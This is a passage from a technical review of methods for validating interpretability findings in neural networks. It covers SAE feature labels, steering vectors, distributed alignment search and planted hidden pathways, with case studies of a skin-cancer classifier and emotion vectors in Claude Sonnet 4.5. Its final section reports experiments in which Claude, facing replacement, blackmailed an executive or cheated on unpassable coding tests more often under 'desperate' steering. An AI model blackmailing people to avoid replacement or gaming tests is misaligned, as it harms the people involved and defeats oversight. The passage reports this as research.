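People usually name features after the inputs that activate them, so choosing a feature by its name tends to select features that steer poorly. Arad and colleagues instead amplify each feature once, on a neutral prompt, and keep it only if the words it should promote become likely. On *AxBench*'s concepts in Gemma-2-9B, the strictest filter raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The unfiltered scores were already higher than the 0.191 and 0.140 that *AxBench* had reported for SAEs, so other differences in the procedure account for part of the improvement over *AxBench*. The filtered scores also cover only the features that passed.

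In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled SAE features using posts that people had tagged on question-and-answer sites. They also filtered features by their effect on the output and set a separate steering strength for each one. Together, these steps brought SAE steering close to a standard fine-tuning method, though still behind prompting. Poor labels were probably one reason SAEs scored low in *AxBench*.

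### Whether a vector that steers is the concept

Suppose a vector passes the sweep and, at some layer, reliably makes a model write about the sea. The vector might still represent something else that leads to the same words, such as sailing or summer holidays.

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026) tests statistically whether steering vectors encode their intended concepts. If a vector encodes a concept, decomposing it into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features should recover the feature for that concept more often than chance. Shukla tried this with 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The 20 strongest features included the right one at most 0.4% of the time, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors computed directly from activations matched some features, but mostly ones for formatting and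 syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were almost perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

This result could mean that the vectors don't represent the concepts, or that SAE features are a poor standard for judging them. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, had already given reasons to doubt the standard. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, but a steering vector is a difference between activations, so it is much shorter and lacks the components that all activations share, which the SAE's offsets are meant to cancel. When they put a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) through an SAE, four of the five strongest features were the same as for a vector of zeros. The strongest feature had a value of 95 for the steering vector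 and 89 for the zeros. Making the steering vector longer did not solve the problem, because it did not restore the missing components.

An SAE also can't give a feature a negative strength, but a steering vector may work partly by turning features down. Of the features active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were stronger on the prompts without the behaviour, and the SAE gives these no weight. It can also activate the wrong feature instead. One feature that the vector should have suppressed pointed nearly opposite to an unrelated feature (cosine −0.82), so the unrelated one appeared to be active.

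These objections apply fully when the vector goes through the SAE's encoder. Comparing the vector with the decoder directions avoids the offsets and allows negative values, but it still requires a dictionary with a correctly labelled feature for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's work gives reason to doubt the labels. In the toy network, a layer-2 dictionary can also contain $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The correct steering vector for stripes, $(1, 1)$, is then an equal mixture of these two features and matches neither.

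Shukla compares the matches with null baselines, which protects against chance matches but not against missing a feature that is there. To help decide between the two readings, a researcher could add a positive control by running the same test on ordinary activations from texts that clearly show each concept. If the right feature appeared for most texts but for almost no steering vectors, the problem would be in the vectors. If it were missing in both cases, the researcher would learn little about steering.

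Evidence that doesn't depend on SAEs also suggests that a successful steering vector shouldn't be equated with the concept. *Causality ≠ Invariance*, a paper at ICLR 2026, extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found them nearly perpendicular. At least one of the vectors must therefore contain a lot of information about the question format. Nadaf cites a study that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behaviour.

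*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) describes a successful intervention on directions that did not represent arithmetic truth, even though their effect suggested they did. Three language models judged whether arithmetic statements were correct, and a search for directions that control the verdict found a small set that could turn wrong verdicts into right ones. On new examples, a probe on these directions did no better than chance at distinguishing true statements from false ones, while another probe predicted the model's own verdict perfectly, whether or not that verdict was right.

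## Whether a successful intervention used the model's own mechanism

An intervention can produce the right answer through a mechanism that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. Standard steering is especially prone to this problem because the researcher adds a vector of arbitrary length and checks only whether some behaviour increases. In a stricter experiment, the researcher gives the concept a value that the network computed on another input, and predicts exactly what the network will answer.

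### Swapping a concept between two inputs

In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, the researcher runs the network on a "source" input and stores one layer's activation. They then run it on a "base" input, replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds the concept with the stored values, and let the later layers continue. If the concept lies along a direction $d$ of length 1, the edit is

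$$a_{\text{base}} \;\to\; a_{\text{base}} + \big(d \cdot (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}})\big)\, d.$$

In the toy network, layer 1 holds $(c,\ s)$. The base shows grass without stripes, $(-1, +1)$, and the source shows stripes without grass, $(+1, -1)$. Replacing the base's first number with the source's gives $(+1, +1)$, and the output rises from 0 to 2. An actual photo of stripes on grass also gives 2, so the swap had the expected effect if the first number records stripes.

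This prediction came from a simple algorithm, "add stripes and grass". Causal abstraction is the relation between a network and an algorithm it implements. Each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect on the answer as changing that part. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, measure how closely this holds using interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where" because the researcher first picks an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network.

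The variables need not line up with single neurons. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden numbers are

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. Take $(0, 1)$ as the base and $(1, 1)$ as the source. Swapping $x_1$ should change the answer to "true", but swapping $h_1$ gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, which is still "false". The hidden numbers are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates them back, swaps the first number and restores the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

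Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It performs many swaps and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the network's answers match the algorithm's, without changing the network's weights. The researcher chooses the layer and how many dimensions to swap, although a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number of dimensions too.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With 16 units per layer, DAS found the two equality judgements at layer 1 with up to 100% accuracy, compared with 60% for a search over groups of neurons. Its best accuracy was 57% at layer 2 and 50% at layer 3, where guessing gives 50%. The network had presumably merged the two judgements into an answer by those layers, so a variable can exist at one layer and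 have no counterpart at the next.

Their other experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a part of layer 9 that seemed to record whether one word entails another, again with 100% accuracy. But a second search could split this part almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The layer held the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation, rather than the relation itself.

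### Changing one layer and blocking another

A swap at one layer does not show whether the network passes the concept on to the vector found at a later layer. Testing that takes four steps:

1. Change the concept at the early layer and record the change in the output.
2. Check that the reading at the later layer changes as expected.
3. Repeat the early change, but hold the later concept at its value from the unedited run.
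4. Change only the later concept, leaving the early layer alone.

If $a$ is the later layer's activation in the unedited run, $a'$ its activation after the early change, and $v$ the later concept vector, holding the concept means

$$a' \;\to\; a' - \frac{v \cdot (a' - a)}{v \cdot v}\, v.$$

Some invented networks show how to interpret the results. Let $c$ be the concept's value at the early layer and $m$ its value at the later one. Raising $c$ from 0 to 1 raises $m$ from 0 to 1 in every one of these networks, so we can't tell them apart by reading the later layer.

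| Output | Effect of changing $c$ | Effect with $m$ held | Effect of changing only $m$ | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4m$ | 4 | 0 | 4 | Everything runs through $m$ |
| $3m + c$ | 4 | 1 | 3 | A quarter bypasses $m$ |
| $4c$ | 4 | 4 | 0 | The network ignores $m$ |
| $4\max(m, b)$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | A second pathway, $b$, also carries the concept |

In the last row, $b$ is another direction at the later layer that follows $c$. Holding $m$ alone changes nothing, but holding $m$ and $b$ together removes the effect. Step 4 distinguishes this case from the network that ignores $m$.

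In an image classifier, the remaining effect may run through a shortcut around the layer. In a transformer, no route goes around the complete residual stream, so the effect must run through another direction or another token. Holding the complete stream fixed at every token would remove any effect, so it would provide no evidence about the concept. Self-repair after the block can also leave some of the effect in place.

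The result depends on choosing the right vector at the later layer. In the toy network, raising $c$ from −1 to +1 at layer 1 moves layer 2 by $(2, 2)$ and raises the output by 2. Holding layer 2 fixed along the maximum-margin vector, $(1, 0)$, restores only the first number, so the full effect on the output remains, as if the intervention had bypassed the model's own mechanism. Holding it fixed along the difference of means, $(1, 1)$, removes the effect. So does holding it fixed along the grass direction, $(0, 1)$, because the output depends only on the second number. But only $(1, 1)$ returns the whole layer-2 activation to its original value, which is a reason to check the activation as well as the output.

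### Waking a dormant pathway

DAS searches for a direction that produces the right answer, and such a direction need not be one that the network uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden numbers. For an input $x$, the network computes

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. The third varies with the input and normally determines the output. If we take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, and swap along the direction $d = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two numbers equally, the base activation changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, which is the correct answer for the source, even though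 the swap left the third number unchanged.

They looked for this in GPT-2 small using the same kind of sentence as the backup-head experiments, where the right next word is "Mary", not "John", and swapped information about which name came first. At the MLP of layer 8, a learned direction reduced the lead of the right name over the wrong one by 46.7%, while swapping the MLP's entire hidden activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%. In the residual stream, a learned direction cut the lead by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the same removal. They regard that direction as genuine.

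Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to the direction for the third number in the three-number example, which everyone agrees is genuine. Part of that direction also has no effect through the output weights, and without that part the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a correct explanation. They also point out that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

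Makelov and colleagues anticipated the objection about accuracy. They reply that several components often share a task, so one can matter a good deal without changing the answer by itself. We think this shows that the removal test can't settle the matter, but it doesn't explain why part of an MLP's activation should halve the lead when the whole activation doesn't reduce it at all.

### Comparing the part with the whole

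Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn that comparison into a general check. Swapping the whole activation involves no learning, so its effect must come from what the network computed there. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the source and base activations and $w$ is the gradient of the output, then for small changes

$$\text{effect of swapping along } d \;\approx\; (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

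For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of swapping everything. One direction can have a larger effect than the full swap only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the full swap has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. With $w = (0, 1)$, the full swap has no effect, but the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

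DAS usually rewards a larger effect, so it tends to select such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two kinds of swap at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and position in the sentence across six small language models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole swap at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the output although the whole swap had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another position. Most of those DAS effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

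The training objective accounts for much of the excess effect. At the last activation before the output, swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input, so this is the correct effect. DAS with its usual objective produced a median of 1.64 to 3.00 times that effect, depending on the model. When trained to match the correct effect, it came within 3.0% (median).

If swapping the learned direction has no larger effect than swapping the whole activation, that doesn't prove the direction is the right one. In the three-number example, swapping all three numbers also changes the output to 5, so a direction that relies on the dormant pathway passes this check.

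### Activations the network never produces

Combining parts of two activations can create one that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), illustrates this with activations that fill a circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, about $1.41r$ from its centre. In language models, they found that difference-of-means edits, SAE reconstructions and DAS all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

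Leaving that distribution does not always affect the output. In the toy network, layer 2 produces only $(1, 2)$, $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(-1, -2)$. Swapping the first number of $(1, 2)$ into $(-1, -2)$ gives the unnatural activation $(1, -2)$, but the output does not depend on the first number and stays at −2. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless. The swap fails to change the concept, so it does not produce a misleading success.

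A hidden unit can turn this failure into one. Suppose the network adds twice the value of

$$\text{ReLU}(p - q - 2)$$

to its output, where $(p, q)$ is the layer-2 activation. The unit is 0 for all four natural activations, so the network behaves as before on every input. For $(1, -2)$ the unit is 1, and the output becomes $-2 + 2 = 0$. This is exactly what the algorithm predicts for stripes without grass. Grant and colleagues call a divergence of this kind pernicious, though they stress that the harm depends on the claim. Someone who wants only to control the output may not mind how the edit works.

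Adding a penalty for unnatural activations to DAS training reduced the divergence in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. But the penalty applies to harmless and pernicious divergence alike.

### Maps that are too flexible

Standard DAS can only rotate activations. Nonlinear maps can fit more, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that sufficiently complex ones align an algorithm almost perfectly even with networks that cannot do the task. If such a map can identify the input from its activation, it can compute the algorithm's answer itself and produce an activation that leads the network to that answer.

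Linear maps came close to a perfect alignment only in the fully trained network, which is a good reason to prefer them, but they can still give misleading results. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks, accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but improved as the hidden layer became far larger than the 16-number input. An untrained network of the same size is therefore a useful null baseline for a swap, as it is for a probe.

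### Pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions use the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got round this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. They added units of the form

$$\text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP, $u$ is a chosen direction and $b$ is slightly higher than $u \cdot x$ on any test prompt. The units were therefore silent on every prompt, like the extra unit in the toy network, and fired only when an intervention pushed the later layer beyond its usual range.

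There were four kinds of pathway. In the first three, the units wrote directly to the output, drove one existing neuron, or drove 64 neurons, and all three could push individual units outside their natural range. The fourth kind drove 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was unusual. Switching the pathways off then showed how much each intervention had depended on them.

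Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models for two tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "the king from Paris said that", and choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. The table shows the percentage of successful swaps in which the planted pathway supplied more than half of the decision margin. "Visible" means pathways that push individual units out of range.

| Model | Gender, visible | Gender, in range | Agreement, visible | Agreement, in range |
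|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 16.5 | 0.2–7 | 6.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 15.9 | 17–26 | 17.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 5.7 | 46–47 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 24.9 | 47–76 | 38.2 |

On the gender task, 81 to 100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through visible pathways, even though the models also had their own mechanism. On subject-verb agreement, DAS mostly did not use these pathways in GPT-2, which Liu and Chen attribute to a strong natural signal. In the larger models, a much higher share of the successes ran through them. DAS apparently uses whichever route is easier, so a high interchange accuracy does not indicate which route it used.

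These percentages don't measure how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models. The planted pathways were also powerful, since exceeding the natural range by one standard deviation moved the difference between the two answers' scores by about 3.

### Checks at later layers

Liu and Chen found that wrong-mechanism successes usually don't look unusual at the layer where the researcher made the edit. On the gender task, they were closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were, perhaps because a small edit was enough to trigger a planted pathway.

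Their own check looks downstream. They record the range of each later MLP neuron on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, repeat the intervention with every neuron confined to its range, and measure how much of the decision disappears:

$$\frac{\text{loss of margin when later neurons stay in range}}{\text{typical margin on ordinary prompts}}$$

In the toy example, holding the extra unit at its natural value of 0 changes the output from 0 back to −2, so the intervention no longer appears to succeed. A variant first replaces each later activation with the nearest match built from similar natural activations, which can also remove unusual combinations.

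The table shows how well these checks identified wrong-mechanism successes, which are those whose answer changed when Liu and Chen switched the pathway off. Each score is the chance that a wrong-mechanism success ranks above a genuine one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

| Check | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations at the edited layer | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
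| Keep later neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Match to natural activations, then keep in range | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Liu and Chen acknowledge that some of the success on visible pathways is built into the setup, because confining a planted silent unit to its natural range switches it off. The in-range column is the fairer test, and there the matching step helped in the larger models, with scores of 0.73 to 0.85 except on Qwen's gender task, where it did no better than guessing.

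In the unaltered models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring only about visible pathways, because in the altered models the same criterion caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through those pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most obvious directions in unaltered Qwen, about 30% of successes on the agreement task relied on neurons outside their range. These interventions may have worked through a mechanism that the model never uses, but later layers that compensate for the confinement could also have distorted the measurement.

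Researchers can also use later layers to guide the search for a direction. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised DAS for producing unnatural activations after the edited layer. With this penalty, the share of successes on the gender task that ran mainly through visible pathways fell from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the genuine directions, the remaining successes still ran almost entirely through the planted pathways.

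Their check covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it misses pathways through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested those by fixing all later attention patterns at their values from the unedited run. In one film-review example, DAS at the word "cherished" had 8.5 times the effect of the whole swap, and fixing attention removed 89% of the DAS effect. Across all the places they tested, fixing attention removed 58% of the amount by which the DAS effect exceeded that of the whole swap, while the whole swap kept 90% of its effect. The learned directions had often worked by making a later token attend more to the edited one.

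A researcher can also compare the edit with how the hidden state moves when the input itself changes. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamical Parameters* for nine models that forecast time series. They generated pairs of histories that differed in only one property, such as the slope of a trend, and calculated the small change in a hidden state that would correct the forecast. These edits worked well. But when the slope in the input changed, the hidden state usually moved in a different direction, and the forecast responded too weakly. The later layers could therefore use the edit, but the models did not normally produce it. The successful edits also lay in a small set of directions, but this is weak evidence of a dedicated mechanism, because edits aimed at shuffled, incorrect forecasts often lay in an equally small set.

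## Choosing layers and controls in a complete validation

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the researcher reports results from only the best of many layers or compares the concept with unsuitable examples. Two studies, one of a skin-cancer classifier and one of Claude Sonnet 4.5, show how much these choices matter.

### Picking the best of many layers

Suppose a researcher tests a concept at each of 32 layers, using a threshold that a meaningless vector passes 5% of the time. If the tests were independent, the chance that a meaningless vector passes at one or more layers would be

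$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81.$$

The layers of one network share their inputs, their labels and much of their content, so their tests tend to pass or fail together. This lowers the chance of at least one false positive below the 81% expected from 32 independent tests at the 5% level. If all 32 tests always had the same result, the chance would be 5%. If they behaved like four independent groups, it would be $1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%$. The true value usually lies between 5% and 81%, and the number of layers alone does not determine it.

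The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/32 \approx 0.0016$. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5% or less however the layers depend on one another, but it is stricter than necessary when they are closely linked. A permutation test takes the dependence into account. The researcher shuffles the concept labels, repeats the whole search with the same shuffled labels at every layer, and records the best layer's score. After 999 shuffles, the best score from the original labels is significant at the 5% level if at most 49 of the shuffled scores equal or exceed it.

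A permutation test also needs enough possible arrangements to reach the significance threshold. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six moral categories, such as care and loyalty, and tested whether their vectors fall into the two groups of three that a psychological theory predicts. Six categories can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, and the test could not have supported the theory at the 5% level. Meeting the corrected threshold for 32 layers would take at least 640 arrangements.

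Choosing the best layer also exaggerates the size of an effect. If probes at 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the researcher tests each on a separate set of 100 examples, the best one will score almost 80% on average. Using the same 100 examples for every layer reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Reblitz-Richardson studied moral dilemmas that set one category against another. A larger share of a dilemma's vector lay in the plane of its two categories' vectors than in the planes of unrelated pairs. The difference was 0.074 of the vector's squared length with each dilemma taken at its best layer, and 0.052 averaged over all layers. The paper reports both figures and describes the larger one as biased upward, though some of the gap may be real variation with depth.

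To avoid the exaggeration, a researcher can split the examples into three parts, then fit the vectors on the first, choose the layer on the second and measure the effect on the third. The second part is unnecessary if the layer is fixed in advance. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), for instance, steers every model at its middle layer. But a fixed layer may be the wrong one, as the middle layer was in Billa's experiments.

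A researcher can also make a prediction about depth before testing, as Henry did for where removing a concept would work best. The prediction failed, but without it a search would still have found some best layer, which would have been easy to explain afterwards.

### Negative examples

The negative examples affect a concept vector as much as the positive ones do. Say two unrelated concepts have average activations $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the researcher uses the same negative examples, with average $n$, for both. The differences of means, $p_1 - n$ and $p_2 - n$, then both contain $-n$. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $n$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the cosine similarity of the two vectors is

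$$\frac{(p_1 - n)\cdot(p_2 - n)}{\lVert p_1 - n\rVert\,\lVert p_2 - n\rVert} = \frac{n \cdot n}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2} = 0.5,$$

although the concepts have nothing in common.

Reblitz-Richardson found almost exactly this in OLMo-2 1B, a small language model. Vectors for six non-moral concepts, including tense and sentiment, had an average similarity of 0.53 when they shared a pool of 40 neutral statements. The average fell to 0.013 when each positive sentence had its own neutral counterpart, matched in length, structure and topic. The six moral categories averaged 0.26 with matched counterparts, so they seem to share something. It is unclear whether this is moral content or just emotional charge, because the comparison did not include a matched set of emotional but non-moral concepts.

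### Random seeds and repeated fits

Refitting the vector on resampled examples shows how much of it is due to chance. Reblitz-Richardson did this 200 times for each moral category, drawing from the same 32 sentence pairs. From layer 6 onwards, the new vectors' average similarity to the originals was above 0.8, with one exception just below. In the first six layers, the average was mostly between 0.74 and 0.80, even though the probes there were already at least 87.5% accurate. The six categories looked most distinct at one of these less stable layers, so choosing a layer on that basis would have led to an unreliable one.

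Resampling cannot reveal a flaw that all the examples share, so a vector can be stable under resampling and still look quite different from one fitted to another dataset. In a larger OLMo model, resampled vectors had similarities of 0.72 to 0.85 to the originals. Reblitz-Richardson also fitted vectors to 30 short scenarios that other researchers had written and validated, but these had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21 to the originals. With five scenarios per category, a lot of this gap may be noise.

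The starting point of a probe's training also matters. In an early run without a fixed random seed, the similarity among the moral vectors seemed to jump between about 0.28 and 0.38 as the language model's training progressed. The jumps vanished when every probe used the same seed. But using a single seed hides how much the result would vary with others, so it is better to repeat the analysis with several.

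More repetitions can make a trivial effect statistically significant. Suppose a concept's average TCAV score is 0.52, the null baseline is 0.50, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. With $R$ vectors on each side, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{0.52 - 0.50}{0.1\sqrt{2/R}}.$$

With the 30 vectors that Nicolson and colleagues use, $t$ is 0.8, which is far from significant. With the 500 that Kim and colleagues typically use, $t$ is 3.2 and the p-value is about 0.002, although the effect is just as small. The vectors share their positive examples, so the p-value reflects only the variation from the negative ones.

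### Matched random vectors

A steering experiment needs to rule out that any vector of the same length would have had the same effect. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B towards using analogies. The analogy vector raised the model's overall score from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it unchanged at every strength. Subtracting the analogy vector made analogies worse on prompts that naturally invite them, which is further evidence that the direction matters. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* uses several random vectors that are perpendicular to one another and match the concept vector's length at each steering strength.

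Random vectors are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because a model's output responds strongly to only a small share of all directions. Vectors for unrelated concepts, made with the same method and scaled to the same length, are a stricter comparison.

Even when the lengths match, the damage to the text can differ. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the writing fluent, while steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. Three raters who didn't know which text was which agreed that the emotional tone had shifted as intended. If the experiment had measured only anger, the garbled text would have counted as a success.

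### The melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues reconstructed a published study that used concept vectors to examine one layer of a skin-cancer classifier. The original data were not public, so they trained a ResNet-50 on similar images to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions. Given one image of each kind, the network scored the melanoma higher 91% of the time.

They fitted vectors at several layers for 12 clinical concepts labelled by experts, such as irregular streaks, and for three possible confounders: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. Each concept had 70 positive images and 30 vectors.

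With random images as negatives, the clinical vectors were only 50 to 65% accurate. Using negatives that the experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60 to 75%. The vectors for the confounders reached 80 to 90%, probably because the confounders are visually simpler.

The clinical vectors then failed a check on their meaning. Regular and irregular vascular structures are opposites, so their vectors should point in roughly opposite directions, or at least be less similar to each other than to the other vectors. With "absent" images as negatives, opposite concepts often had the most similar vectors. The vector for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 to the vector for irregular structures and zero or less to every other vector. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the shared negative images and conclude that the vectors do not represent the concepts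 they are named for.

The concepts' shared content could also explain it. Let $s$ be the change in the activation when streaks are present, and let regular streaks add $r$ while irregular ones subtract it. Relative to images without streaks, the vectors are $s + r$ and $s - r$. If $s$ and $r$ are perpendicular, their dot product is

$$(s + r)\cdot(s - r) = \lVert s\rVert^2 - \lVert r\rVert^2,$$

which is positive whenever the presence of streaks changes the activation more than their regularity does. Both vectors would then mainly detect streaks. Training regular streaks directly against irregular ones would leave $2r$, the difference that matters to a dermatologist.

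The TCAV scores were much the same with both sets of negatives, although one set produced vectors that could barely detect the concepts. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set can give meaningful TCAV scores. Yet irregular and atypical structures scored high for melanoma, as medical knowledge would suggest, and many clinical concepts had consistent scores across layers, so someone who had looked only at the scores would probably have reported that the network reasons like a dermatologist.

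For the confounders, they also checked where in the image each vector was largest by calculating its norm at each location in the activation grid. At early layers, the vector for dark corners had its largest values in the corners, as it should. The vector for dark borders had its largest values only at the top, which suggested that the example images were lopsided. Randomly flipping the images made the vectors more accurate and produced significant TCAV scores at more layers, but the norms for dark borders stayed mostly lopsided.

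Even then, rulers appeared to count towards melanoma at layer 3.4 and against it at layer 4.2, although the vectors' accuracy at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point. The result at layer 4.2 deserves less weight because only linear steps follow that layer in a standard ResNet-50, so each vector there can score only 0 or 1.

The study supports the claim that the confounders can be read from the layers tested, though dark corners and borders became harder to read in later ones. The location maps give some support for specificity, mainly for dark corners in early layers. For the clinical concepts, the evidence that they can be read is weak, and there is evidence against specificity. Agreement between TCAV scores doesn't establish that the vectors at different layers represent the same concept. The evidence that the network uses dark corners is weak, and the evidence for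 rulers is inconclusive. Adding dark corners to lesion images and measuring the change in the melanoma score would test more directly whether the network uses them.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write the stories behind their 171 emotion vectors and banned each emotion's name and direct synonyms, so that the vectors could not simply learn to detect those words. Yet the "desperate" vector still promoted "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt" when they applied the model's output map to it. Stories about the other emotions served as the negative examples, so each vector captures what distinguishes one emotion from the rest rather than what distinguishes emotional text from neutral text.

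#### Reading at different depths

The vectors also responded to suitable passages in large collections of ordinary documents and to prompts that implied an emotion without naming it. One test varied only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol. A dangerous dose activated the "terrified" vector more than a safe one, but only in later layers. In early layers, the response at an emotion word was about the same whether the text said a person felt the emotion or didn't, but in late layers the response to the negated version fell to almost zero. Vectors from early layers therefore seem to track emotional words, while those from later layers seem to track the emotion that fits the context.

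The researchers also trained a probe to detect a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker hides it. On new dialogues of the same five types used in training, it identified the right one of 15 emotions 39 to 83% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, so the researchers declined to interpret it as a representation of hidden emotion. The test dialogues, which were made in the same way as the training dialogues, had not exposed this problem.

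#### Stable geometry

To compare layers, Sofroniew and colleagues calculated the similarity between every pair of emotion vectors at each of 14 layers in the central part of the model, and then compared these tables between layers:

$$C_l[i,j] = \cos(v_{l,i},\, v_{l,j}), \qquad R(l,m) = \cos(C_l,\, C_m)$$

The tables were similar from the early-middle layers to the late ones. Fear stayed close to anxiety, for example, and joy stayed far from sadness.

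This shows that the emotions keep their arrangement, which is weaker than showing that the vectors are the same. Applying the same rotation to all the vectors at one layer would change their directions but not $R$. The study also found that the model represents the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's emotions along nearly perpendicular directions, yet the two sets have very similar tables. Matching tables can therefore belong to vectors that represent different things. The study presents the arrangement as a sanity check and says that simple word embeddings would probably show something similar.

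Results were less stable across layers in a smaller model. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average similarity between 20 emotion vectors in SmolLM2-1.7B of 0.960 a quarter of the way through, 0.357 halfway, 0.407 at three quarters and 0.930 at the end. The two studies are hard to compare, though, because the Claude study subtracted the average over all emotions, which makes the vectors add up to zero. Vectors that add up to zero can't all be nearly parallel, so the SmolLM2 vectors must retain a component shared by all the emotions, and its size may account for much of the change with depth.

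#### Steering and its controls

In one scenario, Claude acts as a company's email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. The table shows how often Claude used blackmail or cheated on the test. A strength of 0.05 means 5% of the typical length of the residual stream.

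| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail (%) | Cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 | 100 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 | 0 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 | 100 |

The coding column comes from one task with an especially large effect. Across seven such tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. The blackmail tests used an earlier version of the model because the final version identified the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

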